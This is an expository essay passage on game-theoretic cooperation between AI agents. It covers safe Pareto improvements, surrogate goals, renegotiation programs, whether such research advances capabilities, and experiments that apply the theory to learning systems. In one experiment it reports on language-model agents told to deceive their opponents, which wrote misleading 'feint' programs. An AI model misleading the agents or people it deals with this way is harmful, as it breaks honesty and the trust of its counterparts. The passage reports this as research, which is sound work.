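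Players who can't pay each other may be able to commit to destroying some of their own payoff, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call burning money. Burning money can help because a new payoff must lie exactly on the line, and the available outcomes may overshoot it. For two players, an SPI of this kind exists if none of the remaining outcomes is efficient in the full game. One also exists if exactly one remaining pair of payoffs is efficient, that pair gives at least one player her highest remaining payoff, and she has another possible payoff. But if the players had no SPI without burning money, any SPI they gain by burning it can benefit only one of them.

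An outsider's money can help even in ordinary Chicken. The drivers promise to swerve in the real game whatever tokens they play, and they sell an outsider a security that pays 2 if both tokens are Dare and nothing otherwise. After two Dares, the drivers hand over the 2 they earned by swerving, which leaves them with 0 each, as in a crash. After any other pair of tokens, they transfer money between themselves to match the payoffs those moves would have had in the original game. If each driver plays Dare half the time, the security pays out one time in four, so a buyer with accurate beliefs would pay up to 0.5 for it. If the drivers sell it at that price and split the money equally, each driver's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1, without any risk of a real crash.

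Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a scheme like this works in almost every game. If some buyer thinks that every remaining outcome is possible and will pay something for any security with positive expected value, the scheme fails only when all the remaining outcomes have the same total payoff and no deleted outcome has a higher total. The result also assumes that the players make no other commitments before the sale, that the buyer has no influence on play, and that the price doesn't change what the players believe about each other, for instance because they learn it only afterwards. The second assumption matters in practice because the buyer makes money when the drivers fail to coordinate.

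### How often random games allow them

To find out how common SPIs are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games, 50,000 of each size from 3×3 to 9×9. They drew every payoff independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. They searched each game for several kinds of SPI and measured the largest expected gain in total payoff, assuming that all outcomes left after deleting dominated actions were equally likely. The table gives percentages of all games. "New goals for delegates" is the scheme Oesterheld and Conitzer studied in 2022, in which players tell their delegates to play a smaller version of the game with altered payoffs.

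| What players can commit to | An SPI exists | Both players can gain | They favour different SPIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single outcome | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| A single outcome, with payments | 10.1 | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| A token game | 9.0 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| A token game, burning money | 10.6 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| A token game, with payments | 46.3 | 13.3 | 8.4 |
| New goals for delegates | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| New goals for delegates, with payments | 12.1 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

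Token games with payments allow SPIs in 46.3 per cent of games, clearly more than any of the alternatives. They also have the largest mean gain, 0.151, compared with 0.053 for delegates with new goals and payments. But in 33 per cent of all games, only one player can gain from them, and the other has no reason to object or to make any effort. Both players can gain in 13.3 per cent of games, compared with 12.1 per cent for delegates with new goals and payments.

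The results were similar when Sauerberg and Oesterheld drew the payoffs from a normal distribution. They also tried a stronger rule for deleting actions, which removes any action that is worse than some random mixture of others. This made SPIs more common for every scheme, by between 11 and 54 per cent in relative terms. The figures are harder to apply to real negotiations, because real conflicts are not generated at random. A game of Chicken between two companies has its structure for a reason, and there may or may not be an unused action that creates a large surplus.

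Computation would not be much of an obstacle. The main data collection took about 17 hours on a laptop, and linear programming can find the best token game quickly. Finding the best new goals for delegates is harder in theory, but ordinary search was fast enough at these sizes. But a real agent would need a way to bind itself to act on the tokens and, for most of the gains in the table, a way to transfer value. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer any amount without loss, which is roughly true of money between solvent companies but not of most things that states fight over.

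### Surrogate goals

A player can also protect herself from threats by giving her agent a surrogate goal, which is an added goal meant to be the target of threats instead of what the agent originally values. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post. The Center is a research organisation in London that works on preventing conflict between AI systems.

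Suppose an attacker threatens to delete a company's records, worth 100 to the company, unless its AI agent pays 10. The agent pays 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise the attacker carries out the threat. The company's expected loss is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37. Now suppose the company gives the agent a new goal, to preserve a file of random digits. The agent is as likely to pay 10 to protect the file as to protect the records, but a threat against the file costs the attacker slightly less to carry out, so the attacker threatens the file instead. The agent still pays 70 per cent of the time, but when it refuses, the company loses only a worthless file. The company's expected loss falls to 0.7 × 10 = 7.

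The agent must not become more willing to pay, or attackers would have a reason to demand more. It must also not become less willing, or they would go back to threatening the records. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) calls a policy that meets both requirements concession-equivalent. If attackers doubt that the agent cares about the file, the company can make the file a more attractive target by having the agent treat threats against it like considerably more damaging threats against the records.

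The company therefore has to control its agent's goals precisely and convince strangers that it has done so. The change must also last, because if the agent later concludes that random digits are not worth paying for, attackers will target the records again.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues build safe Pareto improvements out of programs that can read each other. In their example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, and the second slot reverses these values. The third slot is worth 1 to each owner, and both get 0 if they don't meet. If each owner thinks the other's program will probably give in to an unconditional demand, each submits a program that always insists on its owner's favourite slot.

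A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, its default, together with a rule that maps bad outcomes to better ones. It runs as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs' rules give the same improvement on that outcome, it plays its part in the improvement. If they don't, it does what its default would have done against the other default.

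If both assistants have a rule to book the third slot when they would otherwise fail to agree, each owner gets 1 instead of nothing. Both assistants still start by demanding their owners' favourite slots, so neither owner has weakened her bargaining position.

### Why an agent might refuse

An SPI leaves every player at least as well off as before, but some players may still reject it. They may worry that making conflict less harmful will lead the other side to bargain harder, much as insured people may take more risks. An agent might demand half of a market if failed talks would lead to a ruinous price war, but much more if they would lead only to a simulated one. Both sides would still do at least as well with the SPI as they would by making these higher demands without it, but one side might be worse off than if nobody had thought of the SPI.

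DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that would prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI, so the counterpart loses nothing by taking part. Some researchers want a stronger condition, foreknowledge independence, which also requires these demands to match what the agent would have demanded had it known beforehand that the counterpart would refuse. For example, an agent meets only the first condition if it demands 60 per cent whether or not the counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50 per cent had it known beforehand that the counterpart would refuse. It's still unclear which condition counterparts would insist on.

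An agent may also worry that opponents will refuse to take part and bargain harder against anyone who does. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, given her own beliefs, a player expects to lose nothing by turning any program into a renegotiation program. The result is the same as before if the programs do not renegotiate, and at least as good if they do. The proof assumes that opponents will not punish her, meaning that they treat a program that is merely willing to renegotiate as they would treat its default. This is reasonable if opponents read the whole program and see that it never acts differently towards them. But DiGiovanni notes that agents may base their demands on cruder signs, such as whether a counterpart uses SPIs at all, in which case the assumption could fail.

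### Choosing among improvements

There are often several SPIs, and the players may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer raised this SPI selection problem when they first proposed the idea. It could bring back the disagreement that SPIs were supposed to avoid. The experiments suggest that how much the problem matters depends on the scheme. In random games where both players could gain, they favoured the same SPI about 97 per cent of the time when they could only give their delegates new goals. With token games and payments, they favoured different SPIs 63 per cent of the time, since payments let each side claim more of the gain.

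DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. In the extended version of their programs, each program has a set of improvements it would accept, which can depend on the other program's rule. If the two sets overlap, the programs play an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under assumptions like the one about punishment, no player loses by accepting enough outcomes to guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. This guaranteed minimum is no better for the opponent than having her demand met in full, so it gives her no reason to demand more.

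The value of this guarantee depends on how bad conflict is. In the scheduling example, it gives each owner 1 instead of 0. In ordinary Chicken, it gives each driver 0.5, the same as swerving would have, so drivers who clash still lose half of the available 2. When two players divide one unit and get nothing if they disagree, the guarantee is worth nothing, because one efficient agreement gives the whole unit to the other player. The result protects players from conflict that is worse than giving in, but does not determine how they divide the gains. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players won't always have an incentive to go beyond this guarantee. DiGiovanni has since acknowledged a flaw in the published program, which offers the fallback even to opponents who bargain more aggressively because the fallback is available. Making the offer conditional seems to fix the flaw, but nobody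 has confirmed this formally.

### The gap in the justification

Oesterheld has raised a deeper objection to his own proposal, and DiGiovanni restates it. An SPI is better than leaving the agents to play as they would have, but it may not be better than every other commitment a player could make. In Chicken with Concede, for example, the first player could bind her agent to dare no matter what. If she expects the second player to respond by swerving, she expects to get 5, and no outcome of the token game gives her more.

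One reply is to use renegotiation, which is meant to improve on every possible program instead of on one privileged default. If a player most wants to submit "always dare", she can make that her default and add renegotiation to it, and the no-punishment argument applies as before. Oesterheld suggests adopting a surrogate goal first and making all other bargaining commitments afterwards. The agent that then sets the demands cares about the surrogate, so it has no reason to treat threats against the surrogate as minor. This approach depends heavily on timing, and DiGiovanni's agenda is partly about the danger that hasty early commitments will rule SPIs out.

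Another weakness of the proofs is that they assume the players choose their programs independently, as if at the same moment. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, before either can verify what the other has done. He reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument does not need simultaneous choices, but says this needs a more careful check.

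Renegotiation programs also require more of a real agent than token games do. Each player has to verify what the other's program would have done against different programs, since otherwise she can't rule out that her opponent demanded more because she was willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can read each other's source code exactly, and leave weaker assumptions to later work. They suggest that conditional climate legislation or blockchain contracts could approximate the model. For AI systems, a surrogate goal might avoid part of the problem if outsiders could verify only the change of goal, but DiGiovanni lists this as an open question.

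## The case that this work adds little to capabilities

Program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements may help agents reach agreements, but there are four reasons to think research on them adds little to AI capabilities. The research produces no model weights, training data, environments or benchmarks. Its theorems mostly show that an outcome exists or is stable, not how to make a model more competent. It deals with failures between agents that are already competent. And much larger efforts are developing the relevant abilities anyway. An employee of the Cooperative AI Foundation makes the last argument in the forum post *Cooperative AI*. The other three are reconstructions, although researchers and funders have stated some of their premises.

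### Research that trains no system

RLHF had an externality because it was a way of training models, so anyone who adopted it got a different model. Some research on cooperation also produces something developers can use in training. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*, a call for work on multi-agent security, lists a past grant for a project that builds socially complex game environments and trains agents in them. According to the grant description, the project serves both safety and capabilities research. A developer could start training agents in those environments immediately, but couldn't use the proof that two FairBots cooperate in a similar way.

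A questionnaire by Hendrycks and Mazeika for assessing a paper's effect on AI risk gives this argument some support. They ask whether the work makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already pursue, and whether it helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning or optimization. They also ask whether the ability in question correlates with general cognitive ability or education in people, and whether the work improves safety by advancing other capabilities. For a typical paper on program equilibrium, the answers would probably all be no. Planning is the least clear case, since an agent that reasons about its opponent's code is in a sense planning, but the theorems assume that reasoning and don't improve it.

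Another question on the sheet is whether the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions or have not been demonstrated on leading models. For game-theoretic research on cooperation, the answer would be yes. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider research with either trait less likely to influence how people build AI, since deep learning has plenty of plausible ideas and an untested one has a fairly low expected value. This lack of influence makes spillover into capabilities less likely, but it also makes a safety benefit less likely.

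The argument's weakness is that "trains no system" describes the project and does not cover what later users do with it. Hendrycks and Mazeika give an example of this when they fill in their questionnaire for a paper on adversarial training, which makes an image classifier more robust by training it on images altered to fool it. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and raises the cost of training, so it seems to have no capabilities externality, but other researchers found that it improved the overall performance of pretrained language models. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention this finding but leave the boxes for general capabilities unticked. They regard the gain as a one-off with limited potential, and in any case it was not part of the paper.

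That is a fair way to assess a paper, but it can't show that nobody will find another use for the idea. In their general advice, Hendrycks and Mazeika go further and ask researchers to measure whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities", which would include uses by other people.

Adversarial training was also already a procedure, so later researchers only had to apply it to another kind of model. Someone who wants to build an agent on Löb's theorem has to devise the procedure first. This extra step makes spillover slower and less likely, but it doesn't limit how large the effect could be if someone devises the procedure.

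The research does produce some data that could improve general reasoning, since machine-checked proofs like those of Duclaux and colleagues could help train systems that write proofs. The gain would probably be small, because a developer whose agents can write such proofs can have them prove theorems about any subject.

### Theorems about outcomes

Tennenholtz's folk theorem, a typical result in this field, only describes what is possible for players who can work out their threat points and predict their opponents. It therefore doesn't help a player who lacks either ability.

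The formal definition of an SPI that DiGiovanni and colleagues use makes this especially clear. Let p be the programs that the players would otherwise submit and U(p) the resulting payoffs. A transformation f of the programs is an SPI if U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p, with a strict gain for some player in at least one case. The condition must hold for both clever and foolish programs. It compares each player's payoff only with what that player would otherwise have received, so two programs that bargain badly can still bargain badly after the transformation, but lose less when talks fail.

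However, many of the proofs are constructive. Tennenholtz proves his theorem by writing down the program, and Oesterheld's simulation program takes a few lines of Python. Research on SPIs also contains algorithms. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* uses linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints, to decide whether a game has an SPI and to find the best one.

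Chicken with Concede is small enough to solve this way by hand. Suppose the scheme has to treat both players alike and replace each old payoff v with a new payoff mv + b, where m is positive. Two constraints determine the answer:

- A player who would have got 5 must not lose, so 5m + b ≥ 5.
- The players have at most 8 to share. An outcome with an old total of 6 gets a new total of 6m + 2b, so 6m + 2b ≤ 8.

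If the four remaining outcomes are equally likely, each player's old payoffs average (−9 + 5 + 1 + 3)/4 = 0, so the new average is b. The second constraint limits b to at most 4 − 3m, and the two constraints together require m to be at least 0.5. The largest possible b is therefore 2.5, with m = 0.5, which gives the scheme 0.5v + 2.5 from the earlier example.

The general version gives each player a separate m and b. A linear program can't require m to be strictly positive, so it also allows schemes in which m is zero and schemes that improve nothing. The program therefore includes an additional variable, μ, and if μ is above zero at the optimum, the solution is a real SPI.

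*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* reports experiments on random games that ran such programs with a standard commercial solver. Finding new goals for delegates is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every large case. But depth-first search, which follows one series of choices to the end and backs up when it fails, worked on these games. So this research has produced methods that people can run, as well as theorems.

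The best reply is that an algorithm for choosing commitments does not make a model better at other tasks. The linear program takes a complete table of payoffs and returns a rule for acting on tokens in that one game. It does not help a model write code, prove theorems, or even do the harder part of a real negotiation, which is finding out what the options are and how much each side values them. It also uses existing optimization software without improving it.

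Counterfactual regret minimization, the procedure from poker research, proved useful beyond poker, but the improvements Dafoe and colleagues report are in other games. Algorithms for SPIs may be similarly limited in scope, though they could also help with any work that involves negotiation. An agent that buys supplies for a company might do its job better with such an algorithm, even though its scores in mathematics and coding stayed the same.

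### Agents that are already competent

The third argument starts from the Foundation employee's point that rational systems that serve their owners well can still produce a result that is bad for both owners. If this failure doesn't come from a lack of ability, fixing it may not require more ability.

The funding criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* fit this view. The Foundation believes that the most important cooperation failures occur between agents with different objectives, so it is significantly less likely to give a high score to research on settings where all agents share one goal. In Hanabi, where all players share a goal, a team usually does badly because its players misread hints or plan poorly, and research that helps them will tend to make them more skilful. More skill would not fix the failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where even two perfect reasoners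 defect.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, which describes one of its priority areas, also distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). Much of the theory of SPIs is about propensities. An agent may need no new ability to accept a lottery over a territory instead of fighting for it. It has to be disposed to accept, and its counterpart has to know that it is.

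A commenter on the employee's post considers surrogate goals and SPIs promising ways to reduce conflict without strengthening abilities that are also useful for harm. The commenter is unsure how developers should introduce them. A "bargaining manual" might be enough, agents might need practice with peaceful bargaining, or the ideas might be so closely tied to an agent's values that developers have to include them early in training. The manual would add little to what a model can do, but practice could add more, since training on negotiations may improve planning in general. How much the work advances capabilities could therefore depend on the method a developer chooses as well as on the theory.

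Hendrycks and Mazeika want cooperative AI, among other aims, to make agents better at games in which everyone can gain, but "subject to capabilities externalities constraints". They therefore do not assume that research on cooperation has no such externalities. They are describing the whole field, including the part that trains agents. Even so, the results they hope for from advanced research mostly concern dispositions and institutions, such as agents that return favours and reputation systems for artificial agents.

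Some of the remedies do require abilities that most agents lack, such as proving what they will do or simulating a counterpart, and this is a problem for the argument. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants research of this kind. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its alignment research agenda, it suggests that the open problems listed by Critch and colleagues might show how observable agents need to be, to one another or to people, to encourage cooperation or discourage collusion. A designer who acted on the answer would change how agents work.

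The size of the capabilities externality also depends on whether one measures single agents or groups. Suppose a company runs ten agents that share a computer and lose half their time to disputes over it, so that together they do the work of five. A rule that ended the disputes would double the group's output without raising any agent's score on a test it took alone.

The theory could also speed up the spread of AI agents without improving any model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers may be able to repurpose advances in safety to make a system more suitable for deployment. For example, a company might not let its agent negotiate with a competitor's agent because a breakdown could be ruinous. If an SPI ensured that breakdowns did little harm, the company might go ahead. Whether this counts as a capabilities externality depends partly on how the term is defined.

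### Abilities that others are developing anyway

The Foundation employee recalls first thinking that the list of abilities cooperation needs sounded dangerous, because understanding others, communicating credibly and making commitments are also useful for deception, manipulation and extortion. The employee still thinks so, but adds that these abilities are "being developed outside of cooperative AI". On this view, the field contributes little to the abilities. Its job is to study them as they emerge and to help the beneficial uses develop ahead of the harmful ones. The employee also sees clear reason to be extremely cautious.

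Hendrycks and Mazeika describe general capabilities as "obviously not neglected" and conclude that safety researchers can leave this work to others and use the results later. Contributing to it may still be harmful. They advise researchers who want to be careful to avoid general externalities altogether, because safety research should improve safety by more than would have happened by default.

If others would make the same discovery anyway, the externality is smaller but not zero. If developers would have found an idea on their own two years later, publishing it now can bring its use forward by up to two years. The argument therefore depends on how close other people are to the same idea, which varies a great deal between abilities. Anyone building a useful assistant has to work on its ability to understand and communicate with people. But an assistant that answers questions doesn't need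 to make commitments to other owners' agents by proving what its code will do, so commercial developers have little reason to study program equilibrium until their agents regularly deal with other companies' agents. By then, though, AI systems might be able to work out the theory themselves.

The way funders choose projects weakens the argument further. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers whether the work in each research area is "likely to be done anyway", and it prioritizes improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support. It is also unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results, because that research can usually be funded elsewhere. If the Foundation chooses well, it funds theory that nobody else was about to produce, even though others may be developing the abilities.

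If research has no commercial backers, developers probably don't want its results yet, so the same criterion also suggests little spillover for now. If developers later wanted the theory, the lack of earlier publications might not hold them back for long, because a large developer could easily pay for several projects of the size that the Cooperative AI Foundation funds. According to the foundation, its grants up to 2025 ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median close to £150,000.

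### What funders screen for

Judging by their rules, funders mostly don't worry about theorems. In *Our grantmaking process*, a funder concerned with AI risk says it tries to screen out grants that are likely enough to cause large harm. It is particularly concerned about work that could significantly speed up AI progress, since this would leave less time to develop and introduce safeguards. A new result about program equilibrium would seldom be screened out for this reason. On its grants page, *ai safety*, Foresight Institute says it is especially interested in proposals that address differential technology development. It prefers researchers to share their results openly unless the work requires confidentiality.

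The Cooperative AI Foundation instead looks for research that advances cooperative capabilities (those that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments) more than dual-use ones. This criterion compares helpful and harmful ways of dealing with others, so a theory that increased the credibility of promises and threats equally would do badly on it, even if the theory added nothing to reasoning or coding. The Foundation invites theoretical and empirical proposals on how far such selective progress is possible. It has not exempted theory from the concern, but it has not published a separate test for gains in general capabilities either.

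UK AISI's reasons for wanting game-theoretic research all concern alignment. It hopes that economic theory will keep alignment methods reliable as models improve and "inspire new ideas for alignment techniques". Its agenda does not discuss whether the same ideas could make agents more capable. But a funder that hopes theory will inspire techniques expects someone to use it, which is in tension with the claim that theory can't advance capabilities because it only describes outcomes.

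### How other areas of safety research compare

In a rare side-by-side comparison, Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas in which rival states might work together by the risk that joint work would advance the global frontier of AI capabilities. The ratings are preliminary.

| Area | Risk of advancing frontier capabilities | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | They mostly confirm claims about a system without improving it |
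| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | They codify existing knowledge |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | It has many uses, but is not critical for capability gains |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | They measure systems, but may include ways to draw out a model's best performance |

Each area gets the same rating for a second risk, that one state's capabilities will gain on the other's.

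Game-theoretic research on cooperation between AI systems is not among the four areas. Bucknall and colleagues do use game theory, but to explain why rival states cooperate and to classify the risks that might deter them. Two of the subareas are more theoretical. Formal verification, which aims to prove that a system meets a specification, belongs to an area with the lowest rating, but Bucknall and colleagues call it a possible exception because it could reveal properties of a system that its developers did not know about. The other is the science of evaluation, including its theoretical basis. They expect such foundational work to be less likely to leak sensitive information or create opportunities for harm, but they don't say whether it would advance capabilities.

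Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning can be extended to game theory only by analogy. A theorem about which outcomes are stable resembles verification, since it describes agents without improving them. A commitment scheme that developers could build into many agents is more like infrastructure. On this reading, the theory would be rated "minimal" or "minimal to moderate". Part of their reasoning resembles the argument that others are developing the abilities anyway. They expect shared infrastructure to add little because so much already exists, and they consider the effect of evaluations minimal compared with dedicated efforts to improve models.

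Their discussion of evaluations also includes an example of research that had a substantial effect without training any system. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" significantly improved its performance on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues report that the instruction is now part of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for some reasoning models. It required no new weights or data, and anyone could copy it. Its effect was so broad because it changed how a model approached almost any problem, whereas a bargaining rule or a surrogate goal applies only when an agent has to deal with others.

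## The case that theory reaches agent design

Commitment schemes and surrogate goals may matter only when an agent deals with others, but researchers have already built other ideas from game theory into AI systems. Some of these improved performance on tasks that involve no other agent. Program equilibrium is the case closest to safety-motivated research. For about twenty years after Tennenholtz published the idea, researchers almost never applied it to systems that learn.

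According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, the obstacle was how learning agents store their policies. An agent trained by deep reinforcement learning is a neural network, and its policy is a list of millions or billions of numbers. To respond to another agent's policy, it would have to take that agent's whole list as input. It would then need a larger network, which would be harder for the other agent to read in turn. The list also describes behaviour poorly, since reordering the units inside a network changes the list without changing what the agent does.

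*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites one of the few attempts, a 2020 experiment by Hutter in which reinforcement learning agents that were transparent to each other did not settle on cooperation. Language models offered a way around the obstacle because they can read and write source code, which describes a policy briefly and in a form another model can follow.

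### Programs that language models write and read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models understand strategic code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod, a public Python library. A model had to predict from each strategy's code whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They checked the predictions by running the strategies. Because a model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, they removed all comments and made two harder versions of the test, one that masked the class names and one that replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

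The best model was o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. It answered correctly for 87.6 per cent of the strategies with their original names, 88.0 per cent with masked names and 84.2 per cent with obfuscated code. Weaker models improved greatly when they reasoned in writing before answering. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent on the original names.

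Program equilibrium gave researchers a reason to measure these models' ability to read code, but it did not create that ability, since Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner trained none of the models. The test is also much easier than FairBot's problem, because the opponent is fixed and does not read any code.

In the second experiment, agents built on Kimi K2, an open-weight language model, played each other over ten stages. At each stage, both agents described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program. The programs then played ten rounds of a game, each with the other's source code as input. Before writing its next program, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the history of play.

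The two games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 whenever the opponent takes one. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

The experiment compared three types of agent, which differed in their instructions:

- Payoff maximizers had to get the highest score they could. They switched between exploiting the opponent and defending themselves, and they were the strongest type in the Coin Game.
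- Cooperative payoff maximizers also had to avoid deceiving or exploiting the opponent. They mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, and they sometimes copied its logic.
- Deceptive payoff maximizers had to mislead the opponent where this helped, including through the way they presented their code. They attempted exploitation most often and were the only type that regularly wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead a reader.

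(A language model, GPT-4o, sorted the programs into these categories, so the pattern depends partly on its judgement.)

The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, though all three types generally earned most against cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which types with above-average payoffs became more common. Plain payoff maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

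The agents relied on program equilibrium less than one would expect from the set-up. Their programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted by rewriting their programs between stages, and only 9.9 per cent of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which need only the history of play. All three types of agent could read code, so comparing them does not show how much that ability added to anyone's payoff.

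Even so, this is an example of agent design drawing directly on safety-motivated research. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner build on work by Barasz, Critch and their colleagues, and received funding from sources including the Cooperative AI Foundation and Foresight Institute. They also tested an agent inspired by a paper Oesterheld and colleagues had published only two years earlier, on programs that cooperate with sufficiently similar opponents. As a next step, they suggest using the payoffs from such games to train agents by reinforcement learning, hoping to steer them towards cooperation, but a developer could use the same payoffs just to make agents better at winning.

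### Rewriting a policy against its counterpart

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, released in December 2025, puts the other agent's code into an optimization loop. With two agents, A and B, the loop runs as follows:

1. Hold B's program fixed. Give its code to a language model, o4-mini, which writes a program for A.
2. Run A's program in a sandbox. If it crashes, return the error message to the model.
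3. Let the two programs play several episodes, and turn the record of moves and rewards into written feedback. Use this feedback to revise the model's instructions, then have it write the program again.
4. After a set number of revisions, hold A's program fixed and improve B's in the same way.
5. At the end, keep whichever pair of programs earned the highest total reward.

The researchers tried the loop on three small games in which both players always get the same payoff. The hardest is the Climbing Game, where each cell shows what each player receives:

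| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Middle** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both players want the 11, but a row player who aims for it loses 30 if the column player chooses the middle. The loop reached the best possible total, 22, immediately, and found the best outcome in the other two games within one update. Knowing the other program does not fully explain this success. If both players choose the middle, they get 7 each and either would get less by switching alone, so responding to the other's code could have left them there. The model also had a description of the game and may have aimed for the best outcome.

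In the fourth task, which was harder, two agents had to collect food on a grid, and both had to pick up each item at the same moment. Some episodes came close to the best score observed, about 0.554, but the average score varied widely and fell in the later stages. The loop therefore returned the programs from its sixteenth step.

This loop leaves out the central part of Tennenholtz's idea, that programs read each other's code when they play. Here only the model reads the opponent's code, while writing a program, so the program can't make a commitment such as "cooperate if the other program cooperates". The tasks don't require such commitments because the players never have conflicting interests. Any improvement is therefore an improvement in teamwork, which is closer to a general capability than the ability to make credible promises to a rival.

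The timing may be better evidence than the scores. The researchers learned of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's work while preparing their own, and they acknowledge that it came first. So two groups independently turned to the same theory soon after language models became good at writing code. The theory's two decades without use were therefore poor evidence that it would stay unused.

### Bargaining between the tasks of one model

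Researchers have also used classical game theory to train models. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) applies Nash's bargaining solution to multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once. A self-driving car, for example, may need to find lanes, other objects and free space. The gradient of each task's error shows which small change to the model's weights would reduce that error fastest, and the changes for different tasks often conflict. If the trainer adds them together, the task with the largest gradient can dominate, and performance on the others may get worse.

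Navon and colleagues treat each task as a player. Let gᵢ be the direction that task i prefers and Δ the change that the trainer makes. The player's payoff is gᵢ · Δ, which measures how fast the error on task i falls. The disagreement point is to leave the weights alone, which gives every task 0. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the payoffs over all changes of a limited size. The result, up to its overall length, is

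Δ = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + ... , where αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ · Δ).

A task that benefits little from the joint change therefore gets a larger weight. The weights and Δ depend on each other, so the trainer has to solve for both together, which the method does approximately.

If two tasks have gradients g₁ = (10, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), adding them gives (9.4, 0.8). The second task's payoff is −0.6 × 9.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = −5, so its error rises. With two tasks, the Nash solution amounts to scaling both gradients to length 1 and adding them, which gives (0.4, 0.8). The payoffs are now 4 and 0.4, so both errors fall, and each task gains the same amount relative to the length of its gradient.

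This works because Nash's solution doesn't depend on the units each player uses to measure utility. Navon and colleagues consider this the only one of Nash's assumptions that isn't natural for multi-task learning, but they keep it because it stops a single large gradient from dominating.

They compared their method with about ten others on each of four benchmarks. The first three rows of this table show how much worse the shared model did, on average, than separate models trained for each task, so lower is better and a negative number means the shared model did better. The last row shows how often a simulated robot succeeded.

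| Benchmark | Plain shared training | Best other method | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven properties of molecules | 177.6% | 77.2% | 62.0% |
| Three tasks on indoor scenes | 5.6% | −0.8% | −4.0% |
| Two tasks on street scenes | 22.6% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Ten robot tasks (success rate) | 49% | 84% | 91% |

In the robot tasks, the shared model matched the 90 per cent success rate of separate models. Training took longer, at 40.7 seconds per episode instead of 7.3. When Navon and colleagues recalculated the weights only once every 100 steps, the time fell to 7.9 seconds and the success rate to 87 per cent.

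Some of this gain would probably have come without bargaining theory, since scaling two gradients to the same length before adding them is an obvious idea. On the molecules, a simple method that adds the logarithms of the errors, and so also ignores their scale, reached 77.8 per cent, better than most of the specialised methods. But the theory gave a single rule for any number of tasks, and that rule did best on three of the four benchmarks and close to best on the fourth.

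Navon and colleagues used Nash's mathematics of bargaining to improve predictions about molecules, the labelling of images and the control of a robot. No agent in these tasks negotiates with anyone, so a bargaining rule can raise general performance, at least when someone finds a part of training that has the form of a bargaining problem.

Others soon extended the approach. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) adapts it to training in which some tasks matter only because they help with another. It uses Kalai's 1977 version of Nash's solution, which gives the players unequal weights. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) applies the approach to mixture-of-experts models, an architecture common in large language models. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of input. The paper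 treats merging experts as a bargaining game in which the players are experts instead of tasks.

### An equilibrium instead of a score

Researchers have also applied game theory to RLHF, the standard example of safety research that also advanced capabilities. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues point out that a reward model cannot represent all preferences because it gives each answer a single score.

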